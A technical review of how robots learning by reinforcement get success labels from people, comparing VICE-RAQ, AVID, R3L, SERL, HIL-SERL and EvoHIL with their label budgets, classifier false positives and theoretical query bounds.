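In *Learning Dense Rewards for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks*, Wu, Lian and colleagues (2020) tested VICE-RAQ on a simulated Kuka arm that had to put a round peg into a hole with 2.4 millimetres of clearance and a USB plug into a socket with 1 millimetre. After 150,000 steps, VICE-RAQ had not succeeded at either task with any of three random seeds. When they made the peg task much easier by starting the peg directly above the hole, it reached a 10% success rate after 50,000 steps. It never succeeded when the peg started close to the hole but out of line with it.

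They say the policy gets stuck because a peg touching the rim looks almost the same as a peg about to slide in, so the classifier gives both similar rewards. This is plausible, but a lack of information in the images cannot be the whole reason, because their own reward did better than VICE-RAQ on both tasks even when it used only images. They trained that reward to estimate how far the task has progressed, using one demonstration and states that the robot reaches by working backwards from the goal.

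The comparison may also understate how well VICE-RAQ performs. The learning curves in Singh and colleagues' simulations run for 300,000 to 800,000 steps. Wu and colleagues do not report how many goal examples or answers VICE-RAQ received, and its performance depends on both.

Mu, Liu and Su (2024), in *DrS*, gave VICE-RAQ unlimited access to the simulator's own test of success, so it was never short of labels. It still failed at all three tasks they tried, which were to pick up an object and hold it at a point in mid-air, to turn on a tap, and to open a cabinet door with a mobile robot. A single policy had to handle many different objects, 74 of them in the picking task.

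The answers were unlimited and always correct, so neither a lack of labels nor human error can explain this failure. Mu and colleagues suggest that a classifier that only separates finished states from all others gives too little guidance early in training, when almost every state is far from success and scores low. They also mention only states confirmed by queries as the baseline's successes. If the baseline started without goal examples, it would have had no successes to learn from until the robot completed the task by accident, regardless of the number of queries.

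Their own method divided each task into stages, such as grasping the handle and pulling the door open, and trained a separate classifier for each stage. It also learned from 100 or 200 demonstrations per group of tasks. A version without stages, which kept the demonstrations and only learned to tell successful attempts from failed ones, reached a similar success rate on the training objects. So a success classifier could guide the robot through these tasks once demonstrations had shown it how to reach the goal. Queries can't show the robot how to get there, because they only label states it has already reached.

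## What have later robot systems kept and changed?

Later real-robot systems mostly kept the success classifier and dropped the active queries. The main exception is *AVID* (Smith, Dhawan and colleagues, 2019), which came from the same university in the same year as VICE-RAQ. In *AVID*, a Sawyer arm learned to operate a coffee machine and to fetch a cup from a closed drawer. The robot queried a person only when the classifier's score passed a threshold.

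### AVID: a question after a promising attempt

In AVID, the user films a person doing the task instead of photographing the robot's finished work. Coffee making took 30 videos and cup retrieval took 20. A neural network called CycleGAN converts each frame into a picture of the robot doing the same thing. It learns to convert one kind of picture into another without matched pairs. The user then picks the moments when each stage of the task ends, such as when the cup is standing in the machine. The converted frames from those moments become the stage's goal examples. Each stage has its own success classifier, whose initial failure examples are all the other robot images.

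The robot chooses its movements by planning. A learned model predicts where a sequence of movements will lead, and the planner searches for the sequence with the highest log-probability of success under the current stage's classifier. The robot makes the first movement of that sequence and then plans again. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The robot attempts the current stage.
2. If the classifier scores the last image of the attempt at 0.8 or less, the robot asks nothing. It returns to the start of the stage, using the previous stage's classifier as its reward, and tries again.
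3. If the score exceeds 0.8, the robot asks the person to press a key for success or failure.
4. After a "yes", the image joins the stage's goal examples and the robot starts the next stage.
5. After a "no", the image becomes a failure example. The robot moves at random from where it stopped and asks several more questions. The system then retrains the classifiers and the predictive model.

After three failed attempts, the system also retrains on the data it has collected. When the robot completes the last stage, it works through the stages in reverse to restore the starting position. The person only has to step in for problems such as a fallen cup.

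With RAQ, the robot shows the person one image at fixed intervals, even if it has achieved nothing. With AVID's rule, the number of questions depends on the number of apparent successes. Suppose four attempts at the mug task end with the odd pose (scored 0.97), the mug on the coaster (0.90), another false positive (0.85) and the blocked view (0.50). With AVID's rule, the robot would ask about the first three. With RAQ, if all four attempts fell within one interval, it would ask only about the odd pose, and the false positive at 0.85 would go unlabeled.

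The threshold also has drawbacks. If a real success scores 0.7, the robot doesn't ask for a label and returns to the start of the stage, undoing its own work. The rule also checks only the last image of each attempt, and it doesn't limit how many label requests a badly overconfident classifier can trigger.

In RAQ, a single rejected image may barely lower the scores of similar ones. AVID addresses this weakness by moving the robot randomly after a "no". This takes extra key presses but provides several labelled images from the region that the classifier has just overrated.

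A "yes" also does more in AVID than in VICE-RAQ. The converted pictures contain faults, such as a displaced gripper or a deformed cup, so the classifier starts with goal examples that the robot's camera would never record. Each "yes" adds a real image to these examples and lets the robot move on to the next stage. If the classifier wrongly passed the first stage of coffee making, the person's "no" would stop the robot from trying to put a cup it wasn't holding into the machine.

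AVID has no old rewards to correct because its planner scores predicted movements with the current classifier each time it plans. A retrained classifier therefore affects the robot's next attempt directly. In RAQ, a correction affects the robot's behavior only after the critic has been updated.

### What AVID achieved

Coffee making took 131 key presses and cup retrieval took 126, each during about an hour of training. That is roughly one press every half minute, compared with one every three and a half minutes in RAQ's mug task. The robot collected 3,015 images during training for coffee making, or about 23 for each key press, and 1,740 for cup retrieval, or about 14 for each press. Coffee making had three stages and cup retrieval had five, so they averaged about 44 and 25 presses per stage, which is close to what RAQ used for a single-stage task.

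Smith and colleagues then tested each method ten times per task, without human help.

| Method | What it learned from | Coffee making | Cup retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVID | Human videos and key presses | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| AVID with planning in raw pixels | Human videos and key presses | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Imitation of the whole converted video | Human videos | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Time-contrastive networks, an earlier video-based method | Human videos | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
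| Imitation from images of a remotely controlled robot | Robot images | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behavioural cloning (copying recorded actions) | Robot images and actions | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

For coffee making, the robot counted as successful if it brought its gripper to within 5 centimetres above the button, because a programmed movement could press the button from there.

AVID's failures were mostly small movement errors, such as knocking over the cup or narrowly missing it. The robot's movements were directed at the correct task, so classifier exploitation does not explain these failures.

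The table doesn't show how much the key presses contributed. The version that planned in raw pixels also had stages, learned resets and human answers, but it never finished either task because Smith and colleagues could not practically retrain its predictive model during training. The table doesn't include a version of AVID with the same planner and no key presses. That robot would have to rely on its classifier to decide when to start the next stage, and with goal examples made by CycleGAN, the classifier would probably often be wrong.

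### R3L: goal images and an empty room

*The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Zhu, Yu and colleagues including Singh, kept VICE but left out the questions. Its system, R3L, was meant to train without anyone in the room to answer them.

AIhub's *The ingredients of real world robotic reinforcement learning* (2020) describes a three-fingered robot hand that had to turn a valve to a given angle and slide four beads along a rod, two to each end. For each task, the user supplied 200 goal images, which took less than an hour to collect. The classifier then trained on equal numbers of goal images and images from the replay buffer. The article describes this as the robot assigning its own reward.

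The 200 images are a modest increase over the 80 goal examples in Singh and colleagues' real-robot tasks. The user does all the work in one sitting, but the images can only show outcomes the user thought to arrange, and nobody can later confirm a success that looks different.

VICE alone failed from most starting positions on the real hand. Zhu and colleagues trace this mainly to the absence of resets, because a hand that has reached the goal stays there and encounters few other states. They alternated the task policy with a second policy that moved the hand toward unfamiliar states and so disturbed the objects. With this addition, the hand succeeded from nearly all starting positions, after about 5 hours of training on one task and 17 on the other. The paper's figures are inconsistent about which task took longer. On the bead task, the trained policy succeeded in more than 80% of trials,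 compared with 10% for random movement.

The second policy may also help keep the scores of real successes from falling, as a "yes" does in VICE-RAQ. In VICE, a real success scores lower as it takes up more of the buffer. Suppose all the goal images show the same outcome, which would otherwise make up 80% of the buffer. By the simple formula for the best classifier, that outcome would score 1 / (1 + 0.8), or 0.56. If the second policy's disturbances cut its share to 40%, it would score 0.71. Zhu and colleagues did not design the second policy for this purpose or measure the effect.

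Learned rewards still slowed training. In a simulated task that gave the learner the object's exact position and reset it between attempts, the policy needed about 700,000 samples with VICE's learned reward and 200,000 with the true reward.

### SERL and HIL-SERL: correcting the classifier before training

*SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a software library for training real robots. Users can write a reward by hand, train a success classifier on labelled images, or use VICE, but the library does not offer active queries. The paper explains how a policy can exploit a classifier and presents VICE as the remedy, yet none of its three main experiments used VICE. The team based the reward for inserting a component into a circuit board on the arm's position, and used classifiers trained on labelled examples for routing a cable into a clip and moving an object between bins.

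With these simpler rewards, policies that started from 20 demonstrations per task succeeded in all 100 trials of every task. Training took 31 minutes for cable routing and 105 minutes for moving the object, which included learning a second policy to put the object back.

HIL-SERL, the successor that Luo and colleagues published later the same year, also uses naive classifiers but lets a person take over the arm during training. The user typically steers the robot for about five minutes to collect 200 success images and 1,000 failure images. The classifier usually exceeds 95% accuracy on test images. The policies reached 100% success on most of the tasks within 1 to 2.5 hours.

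An accuracy of 95% sounds high, but the classifier judges every frame. Suppose it wrongly passed 3% of failure frames, independently of one another. In an attempt lasting 100 frames, the chance of at least one false success would be

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The classifier for inserting a memory module was 97% accurate, and attempts lasted up to 100 steps. If its errors had been false positives spread evenly across those steps, the robot would have received a reward in almost every attempt, whatever it did. The policy still learned the task, so the errors must have been mostly missed successes, or false positives concentrated in places the arm rarely visited.

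Several features of HIL-SERL limit how much the policy explores, which gives it fewer chances to find an odd pose that the classifier overrates. Half of each training batch comes from a store of demonstrations and human corrections. A box around the work area limits where the arm can go. A person also takes over when the robot repeatedly does something useless, such as carrying the memory module away from the motherboard.

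HIL-SERL's *Training on Franka Arm Walkthrough* recommends recording two to three times as many failures as successes for the classifier, including half-finished insertions, insertions in the wrong place and a module held right beside the slot. The user then records demonstrations with the classifier running. A false positive is easy to notice at this stage because the attempt ends with a reward although the module is not in its slot. If one appears, the user should collect more failure images of that situation and retrain the classifier. The user can change the threshold instead, but the guide strongly recommends collecting more data first.

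In the mug task, for example, if the odd pose scores 0.97 and the finished task 0.90, any threshold high enough to exclude the pose also excludes the real success. A new image labeled as a failure can lower the pose's score without lowering the finished task's.

This procedure resembles RAQ's response to a "no", except that a person does the searching. However, the person can find errors only along the routes they steer, and a policy in training takes other routes. Taking over the arm once training begins gives the learner an example of better movements but doesn't correct the classifier, which will still reward the odd pose the next time the robot reaches it. If a false success ends the attempt at once, the person may have no time to take over.

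A user who spots such an error could stop the run, retrain the classifier and resume, since the software can reload the policy and its stored experience. If the buffer stores rewards in the usual way, it would still contain the false successes recorded before the run stopped.

Other groups have adopted the same approach. *HACTS* (2025) trains a robot to close a rubbish bin. Its classifier is built from 200 success images and about 1,000 failures, and runs at every step. Johannsmeier and Narang also use this approach, and their near misses include memory modules that sit unevenly or touch the wrong slot.

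### A key press for every attempt

Some teams skip the classifier and have a person enter the outcome of each attempt. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) mentions a success-or-failure reward that a person enters on a keyboard during HIL-SERL training, and replaces the person with a pretrained vision-language model to reduce the work. Success classifiers are still used, however, in *HACTS* and in Johannsmeier and Narang's system.

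If a person labels every attempt, the policy has no classifier to exploit. It can still be rewarded for a failure that the person mistakes for a success, for instance if a mug looks as though it is on the coaster from where the person sits. The person also has to watch every attempt to the end. HIL-SERL's policy for inserting a memory module trained for 32,000 steps in attempts of at most 100 steps, so a person would have had to label at least 320 attempts in an hour and a half.

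That burden is smaller than it sounds if the person is already there to reset objects and take over the arm. But like any reward of 0 or 1, these labels don't show how much progress the robot has made, so they suit HIL-SERL, which also uses demonstrations and corrections, better than they would suit RAQ.

### EvoHIL: the operator volunteers the answer

A success classifier can start to fail when the lighting changes. Operators of systems like HIL-SERL may see those failures and note the real successes, but a frozen classifier doesn't learn from this. *EvoHIL* (Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) uses the operator's confirmations to retrain the classifier during training. The operator signals when the task is done, and the system records the signal without the robot ever asking a question.

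An attempt earns a reward of 1 and ends if either of two things happens:

- the operator confirms success, or
- the classifier's score exceeds 0.95 for two frames in a row.

The second frame is meant to filter out isolated errors. If 3% of failure frames passed independently, requiring two in a row would cut the chance of a false success in 100 frames from 95% to about 8%. But errors in neighbouring frames are rarely independent, and a robot that holds still in a pose the classifier overrates will easily pass the test.

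Only frames that the operator has confirmed count as successes in the classifier's training data. Every other frame provisionally counts as a failure, even if the classifier has just rewarded it.

Suppose the robot reaches the odd pose, the classifier scores it 0.97 twice, and the attempt ends with a reward. The operator does nothing, so the frame enters the training data as a failure, and the next accepted update should lower the pose's score. If the system had used its own prediction as the label, it would have added the pose as a success example, and each round of training would have strengthened the error.

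The operator's silence therefore serves as RAQ's "no" and requires no effort. But silence can also follow a real success, because the operator is slow or distracted, or because the classifier detects the success first and ends the attempt before the operator reacts. These frames are also labelled as failures. VICE has a similar problem with the successes in its buffer, and in *EvoHIL*, as in VICE-RAQ, confirmed images offset the wrong labels.

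Zhang and colleagues express the bias in a formula:

P(confirmed | image) = q(image) × P(success | image)

q is the chance that the operator confirms a success when there is one. Confirmed labels still rank images correctly if q is the same for every image, but they may not if q varies. Suppose the operator confirms 90% of successes under bright light and 40% under dim light. An ambiguous image under bright light that shows a success half the time will be confirmed 45% of the time. An image under dim light that certainly shows a success will be confirmed only 40% of the time, so a classifier trained on these labels could rank the dim image lower.

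The stored rewards are not updated. In these experiments, a false success also never leaves the buffer, because the buffer holds 200,000 steps and the two runs in which Zhang and colleagues studied the classifier lasted 40,000 and 100,000 steps.

Switching to RAQ's recomputed rewards would take more than a new number in the buffer, because a success also ends the attempt. The usual target for the critic is

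target = r + γ(1 − d) × Q(next state, next action)

where d is 1 if the attempt has ended. A false success has r = 1 and d = 1, so its target is 1. Changing only r to 0 would make the target 0, as though nothing good could ever follow from that state. The system would also have to set d back to 0 so that the target again included what the robot could still achieve. RAQ avoids this complication because its classifier supplies a reward at every step and does not end the attempt.

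### Agreement after the scene changes

Zhang and colleagues studied the classifier on a low-cost arm that had to push a piece of candy and stow a box of medicine. They changed the scene twice during each run and compared the updated classifier with a fixed one. They measured balanced accuracy against the operator's confirmations, so a classifier that always predicted failure would score 50%.

| Task | Steps | Scene changes near | Updated classifier at the end | Fixed classifier |
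|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candy pushing | 40,000 | 12,000 and 26,000 | About 96% | About 46% |
| Medicine-box stowing | 100,000 | 33,000 and 66,000 | About 91% | About 40% |

The updated classifier got worse after each change and then recovered as confirmations arrived. On the stowing task, it fell to about 65% after one change and recovered more slowly and less steadily. During that period, the robot trained on rewards from a poor classifier, and those rewards stayed in the buffer.

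Zhang and colleagues stress that these figures measure agreement with the operator's confirmations, not accuracy on true success. If the operator missed a success and the classifier recognised it, the measure counts the correct answer as an error. The test frames also came from the same growing collection as the training data, and each curve comes from one run. The gap between 96% and 46% is too wide to be noise, but it partly reflects a classifier learning to reproduce the kind of label it was trained on.

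The robot's task performance also suggests that updating the classifier helped. Under changed lighting, the complete system pushed the candy successfully in 93% of 60 trials and stowed the box in 73%. A version without the classifier updates succeeded in 70% and 47%, with 30 trials of each task. Both versions included *EvoHIL*'s other changes, such as a policy that generates short sequences of movements and a final round of training on artificially relit recordings. Each figure comes from one selected policy, so a lucky or unlucky training run could account for part of the difference.

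A fixed reward seems to do little harm while conditions stay the same. In the original lighting, HIL-SERL and *EvoHIL* both pushed the candy successfully in 97% of trials. HIL-SERL dropped to 37% with the mildest lighting change, while *EvoHIL* stayed above 83% even with the most severe one. This comparison doesn't isolate the classifier's effect, because only *EvoHIL* had trained on recordings with altered lighting. A policy that reads camera images can fail in new light even if its reward was always right.

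### Choosing between the designs

The systems differ most in who starts the exchange and what follows a rejection.

| Design | Who starts the exchange | What a "no" does | Do old rewards change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAQ | Robot, at fixed intervals | Adds a failure example | Yes, whenever the learner draws a batch |
| VICE-RAQ | Robot, at fixed intervals | Nothing, since the image is already a failure | Yes, whenever the learner draws a batch |
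| AVID | Robot, when a score exceeds 0.8 | Adds a failure example and starts a local search with more questions | The planner stores none |
| HIL-SERL | User, mostly before reinforcement learning | Prompts the user to record more failures and retrain | No, the classifier stays fixed |
| Keyboard outcome labels | Person, at the end of each attempt | Gives the attempt a reward of 0 | No |
| *EvoHIL* | Operator, on seeing a success | Silence makes the frame a provisional failure | No |

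No experiment has compared these designs on the same task with the same amount of human effort. Their results also depend on more than the labels. HIL-SERL uses demonstrations and a person who can take over the controls, while AVID divides the task into stages and uses a planner.

HIL-SERL's procedure is the sensible default for a short task at a fixed workbench with steady lighting. It puts most of the labelling into a few minutes before training, and its results on real robots are much stronger than those of RAQ or VICE-RAQ. Its weakness is false positives in states that only the policy reaches. Active queries are more useful when the robot explores widely without demonstrations, or when the person is doing something else and needs a prompt to check the robot.

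AVID's trigger could also correct a labelling problem in *EvoHIL*. When the classifier ends an attempt that the operator has not confirmed as a success, *EvoHIL* labels the frame as a failure. The frame may be a false positive, but it may also show a success that the classifier recognised before the operator did. The robot could ask the operator one question at that moment to find out which it was, and would not have to interrupt after any other attempt.

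## How many labels are needed?

In the real-robot runs of Singh and colleagues, the person answered 25 questions for the mug, 50 for the cloth and 75 for the book, and so judged 0.4%, 0.2% and 0.4% of the roughly 6,200, 25,000 and 19,000 states the robot visited. (The text of the paper puts the share at barely 0.1%, which is lower than in any of the three runs.)

The user had also supplied 80 goal examples for each task before training. These belong in the total, because VICE-RAQ uses each one in the same way as a later "yes". With them, the three tasks took 105, 130 and 155 labels, and the goal examples made up about half to three quarters of each total. Counting only the questions asked during training would give the original VICE a total of zero, although according to Singh and colleagues it usually needs about 50,000 goal examples when it learns from images.

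Collecting goal examples may also take the user longer than answering questions. Users of R3L needed up to an hour to collect 200 goal images, and at that rate 80 images would take up to about 24 minutes. Answering 75 yes-or-no questions at five seconds each would take about six minutes.

### Budgets compared

Singh and colleagues contrast their 50 to 75 questions with the roughly one thousand comparisons in an earlier method. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot. With 700 comparisons per task, their method nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight standard tasks. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons.

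| System and task | Supplied before training | Answers | What one answer covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICE-RAQ, pushing a mug | 80 goal images | 25 | One image |
| VICE-RAQ, draping a cloth | 80 goal images | 50 | One image |
| VICE-RAQ, shelving a book | 80 goal images | 75 | One image |
| AVID, making coffee | 30 videos of a person doing the task, 500 other images of a person | 131 | One image |
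| AVID, retrieving a cup | 20 videos of a person doing the task, 300 other images of a person | 126 | One image |
| Rahtz and colleagues, eating apples | 160 hours of exploration by contractors | 700 | A curve over a clip of up to 50 frames |
| Christiano and colleagues, standard simulated tasks | Nothing | 700 per task | Two clips |
| Christiano and colleagues, backflip | Nothing | 900 | Two clips |
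| *HACTS*, closing a bin | 200 success images, about 1,000 failure images, 20 demonstrations | None, but frequent corrections of the robot's movements | Not applicable |

The counts are in different units, so they do not measure effort. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so 700 comparisons took 35 to 58 minutes. The 700 curves took ten hours, or about 51 seconds each. (Rahtz and colleagues also report 90 seconds per curve, which doesn't fit their totals.) The bin task has the largest count in the table, at 1,200 images, but users of HIL-SERL typically collect that many in about five minutes because one person steering the arm labels a continuous stream of frames.

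Answers also differ in how much information they carry. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit, as does a yes-or-no label. In Rahtz and colleagues' study, a curve supplied about 40 reward values in the first round and 25 in the second, but neighbouring values are so similar that they carry much less information than the same number of separate judgements. Many of the 1,200 images are also near-duplicates.

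Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips helped more per comparison but less per frame. People needed a while just to understand a short clip, but beyond a certain length, the time they took rose in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers therefore chose the shortest length at which this held. Single frames would have required significantly more comparisons. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues accounted for the time people take to answer by choosing questions that maximise information per unit of time. In their word-classification task, this cut learning time by more than 57% compared with asking only for labels.

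Counting goal examples also narrows the gap that Singh and colleagues describe. Their totals of 105 to 155 are about a fifth of 700, whereas 50 to 75 is about a fifteenth of a thousand. The tasks also differed. A user could not have specified a backflip with goal images, because no single photograph shows a completed one. On the other hand, Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots received positions and speeds as input, which are easier to learn from than camera images. They still needed tens of millions of steps.

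For a physical robot, keeping someone available to answer questions may be a bigger burden than the number of answers. In the mug task, 25 answers take about two minutes, but they are spread over 90 minutes, and someone has to be available throughout. Halving the number of questions would save one minute of answering and remove a dozen interruptions. For an Atari game, by contrast, Christiano and colleagues estimated that a run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, so fewer labels would have reduced the bill noticeably.

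### A guarantee for noisy answers

In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, Kong and Yang (2023) work out how many answers are enough for their two-phase method to guarantee a good policy when the person can only answer "good" or "bad" and is sometimes wrong.

In the first phase, the agent explores without any reward. A bonus for unfamiliar actions drives it to cover the environment, and it stores the state-action pairs it encounters. In the second phase, it selects some of these pairs for the person to label. It considers all the reward models that nearly agree on the pairs selected so far, and adds the pair on which two such models differ most:

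next pair = argmax over z of [ max over f and f′ of |f(z) − f′(z)| ]

Here f(z) is a model's estimate of the probability that the person calls the pair z good. The agent selects pairs without using the person's answers, so it can list them all first and the person can label them in one sitting. The agent then fits a model to the answers, assigns a reward of 1 wherever the fitted probability exceeds one half, and plans a policy from its stored experience.

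The number of questions is at most

Õ(H × dim_R² / Δ²)

- H is the number of steps in an attempt. It appears because the method learns a separate reward function for each step.
- dim_R measures how complicated the candidate reward models are. It is the larger of two quantities, one of which is the eluder dimension. Roughly, this is the length of the longest list of examples in which each one could still come as a surprise to someone who knew the answers to all the earlier ones. (The other depends on how many models it takes to approximate the whole set.) For models that weigh up d fixed features, dim_R is at most proportional to d.
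- Δ is the noise margin. For every pair, the probability that the person answers "good" must differ from one half by more than Δ.
- The symbol Õ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithms.

Kong and Yang often write the bound as H × dim_R², treating Δ as a constant.

The number of labels needed does not depend on the target accuracy of the policy, because the true reward is either 0 or 1. Once the fitted probability for a pair is within Δ of the right value, it lies on the correct side of one half, so the reward for that pair is exactly right and more labels could not improve it. A more accurate policy requires more exploration, but exploration needs no labels. The number of labels also does not depend on the complexity of the environment's dynamics, because the agent learns how its actions move the mug by trying them and needs the person only to learn what counts as success.

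The tradeoff is that the robot needs more practice time. For a small environment with a finite number of states, the number of exploratory attempts in Kong and Yang's guarantee grows with H⁴, where H is the number of steps in an attempt. For attempts of 100 steps, H⁴ is 100 million. The robot does not have to repeat the exploration for a second task in the same environment, so the method makes most sense for a robot that will learn many tasks there.

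The noise margin, Δ, has a large effect on the bound, which scales with 1/Δ². If a person is right at least 80% of the time, Δ is 0.3 and 1/Δ² is about 11. If they are right only 60% of the time, Δ is 0.1 and 1/Δ² is 100, so the bound is nine times as high. If a mug is half over the edge of the coaster and the person would pass it half the time, Δ is zero and this form of the bound gives no limit. One simple way to save labels is therefore to agree on a precise definition of success before training.

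Kong and Yang also ran a small simulation. Their method needed about 70 answers to get within 0.02 of the best policy, compared with about 200 when it did not choose its questions actively. Getting within 0.01 took about 150 answers and 2,000 steps. The number of answers rose with the target accuracy, which is compatible with the theory because the bound is an upper limit that applies at any target accuracy. With a fixed number of questions, raising the noise margin from 0.02 to 0.1 cut the average error from 0.05 to 0.005.

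### Does the bound cover image networks?

The last hidden layer of RAQ's classifier has 256 units. Suppose that everything up to that layer were fixed and the robot learned only how to weigh the 256 outputs. The classifier would then be a logistic model, which the theory covers, with a dim_R of about 256. One classifier serves every step of an attempt, so the factor H can go. With a margin of 0.3, the formula gives

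256² / 0.3² ≈ 728,000

before constants and logarithms. The whole mug run had only 6,200 states, so a person could have labelled every one of them with less than 1% of that effort.

RAQ trains the earlier layers too, and this makes matters worse. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) examines functions made from a single ReLU, the simple unit from which many image networks are built, including RAQ's classifier. It proves that

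eluder dimension at resolution ε ≥ (R / 4ε)^(d/2)

where d is the number of inputs and R sets the scale of the functions. If R is 40 times ε, a unit with 20 inputs already has an eluder dimension of at least ten billion. Kong and Yang's definition takes the limit as ε shrinks to zero, and in that limit the dimension is infinite even after the logarithmic correction they apply. Their bound therefore puts no limit on the number of labels for a network of this kind.

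Such a network can still work with a limited number of labels. The bound has to hold for the worst possible sequence of images, but a camera above a table records a narrow range of scenes, and training tends to find classifiers that treat similar images alike. The real-robot results show that about a hundred labels can be enough, but this isn't guaranteed, and nobody can calculate in advance whether a new task will need 100 or 1,000.

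### Eight answers for 250 images

A robot can get many more labels from each answer if success lasts once reached, as it usually does when a cloth is draped over a box. In such a task, the 250 images between two questions are a run of failures followed by a run of successes, and either run may be empty. The person can label all of them by identifying the first success, if there is one.

Binary search finds the first successful image by halving the range with each question. Suppose the robot first succeeds at image 180. The person labels image 126 a failure, so the first success must come later. The person then labels image 189 a success, so the first success is at that image or earlier. The next six questions, about images 158, 174, 182, 178, 180 and 179, identify image 180 as the first success. There are 251 possible answers, counting "never", and eight questions are always enough because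 2⁸ is 256.

The search also labels false positives that the person never sees. If the robot passed through the odd pose at image 90 and another misleading pose at image 140, both would become failure examples. RAQ's single question would have exposed only one of them.

Starting with the last image saves more questions. If the person says no, every earlier image is also a failure, and the interval needs only one question. Suppose the mug task has 25 intervals, of which 15 contain no success. Those 15 would take one question each and the other ten at most nine each, so labelling every image would take at most 105 questions. That is about four times as many as RAQ asked, but it yields about 6,200 labels instead of 25.

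*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) used this kind of search to label irreversible states, which are states the simulated robot cannot recover from alone, such as when a peg has fallen off the table. When the robot's classifier predicts that the robot is stuck, the robot asks for help. A person resets the scene and labels the steps since the last visit by binary search, which works because every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible by definition.

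| Simulated task | Requests for help | Labels | Labels per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a mug in its place | 80 | 1,021 | 13 |
| Inserting a peg | 124 | 2,083 | 17 |
| Running at a set speed | About 750 | 8,748 | 12 |

In the first two tasks, the robots asked for help about once every 25,000 steps. Searching that many steps takes about 15 questions, so the label counts are close to the number expected for this method. In a maze, 3,260 answers labelled all 200,000 states. Xie and colleagues still count the thousands of labels as a limitation, and they did not test the method on a real robot.

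The assumption behind the search can fail for success, because a robot may push the mug onto the coaster at image 60 and off again at image 100. If it then asks about the last image and hears "no", it will label 40 real successes as failures. A single wrong answer can also mislabel far more images than in RAQ. If success began at image 30 and the person mistakenly says no to image 126, the search will continue among the later images and mislabel 97 successes. A person who errs 10% of the time has a 43% chance of answering all eight questions correctly. The robot could reduce these errors by ending each attempt at the first confirmed success and asking a second time about the images on either side of the change.

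The 6,200 labels are also less informative than labels for 6,200 distinct images would be, because consecutive images barely differ. In VICE-RAQ, seventy images of the same motionless book would add little beyond the first, and could crowd out goal examples of the other slot. The robot should keep only a few images from each run of successes.

### Asking less often

RAQ asks questions at a constant rate, but Christiano and colleagues asked less often as training went on. Their rate fell by about half each time the number of steps doubled, so each doubling included roughly the same number of questions. If the mug run had followed this schedule from step 250, about five of its 25 questions would have come by step 500, when RAQ would have asked only one or two. Early questions suit RAQ because the policy has not yet settled on a false positive. In VICE-RAQ, questions asked before the robot first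 succeeds are wasted.

Asking all the questions at the beginning does not work. When Christiano and colleagues tried this, the reward model captured only part of the task. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same rally indefinitely.

In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and J H (2025) present SPARQ, a method in which the robot asks a person only if its performance has dropped by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps. After each question it must wait before asking again, and it stops asking when its question budget runs out. They tested SPARQ on a simulated arm that had to pick up a cube, with a program answering in place of a person.

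| Rule | Success rate | Share of query budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 61% | 0% |
| Ask at every step | 100% | 26.6% |
| Ask at random | 100% | 12.6% |
| SPARQ | 100% | 13.2% |

SPARQ needed half as many queries as constant asking, but random asking did just as well with slightly fewer, so the final figures are no reason to prefer SPARQ. Muraleedharan and J H do report steadier learning with SPARQ. They attribute the success of random asking to the easy task. The robot only had to know the cube's position in two dimensions, and many moments were equally useful for a query. The program also gave the robot the correct action to take, which is more helpful than a judgment of whether an image shows success.

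Applying the rule to a success classifier raises a further problem, because SPARQ measures progress with a reward known to be correct. In RAQ, the predicted reward will also rise as a robot learns to reach the odd pose, and the rule will count this as progress. The robot would start asking for labels only when the reward levelled off, after the policy had settled on the false positive. The reward would also level off for a robot that had mastered the task, which would then ask for labels it no longer needed. Progress could still be a useful trigger if a person occasionally checked a few attempts and the robot measured progress by those results.

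### Vision-language models as labellers

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can give verdicts in place of a person, who would eventually tire. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* used such verdicts to train a real Franka arm to close a drawer, pick up an apple and stack a cube. The user supplied three videos of successful attempts for each task. People still guided the arm when it went wrong, though less often as training proceeded.

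How many human labels this saves depends on how often the model is wrong. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a model to judge success from ten frames and a description of the task, using 52,598 recorded attempts. On 268 new attempts by the same type of robot, its balanced accuracy was 95.2%. On 459 attempts from laboratories and robots not in its training data, the model scored a random success above a random failure 89% of the time. Before this training, the model did so 90% of the time, so the training did not help on those attempts.

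*FailBench* (2026) tests a wider range of models on 2,197 attempts from fourteen public sources. The models were reliable when they could recognise a failure from which object had moved. They performed close to chance when success depended on whether two parts had made contact, and none exceeded 60% balanced accuracy on assembly tasks of this kind. Models fine-tuned to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest.

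Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts early in training and 20 succeed. The following figures assume that a model makes both kinds of error equally often.

| Balanced accuracy | Successes it accepts | Failures it accepts | Share of its "yes" verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95.2% | 19 of 20 | 47 of 980 | 71% |
| 60% | 12 of 20 | 392 of 980 | 97% |

Even the better model would add many false positives to the training data, because failures are far more common than successes. But if a person checked only the attempts it labelled "yes", they would check 66 attempts instead of 1,000 and miss only one success. With the weaker model, they would have to check 404 attempts and would still miss eight of the 20 successes. So this approach suits tasks whose outcome is easy to see, such as moving a mug, much better than inserting a connector.

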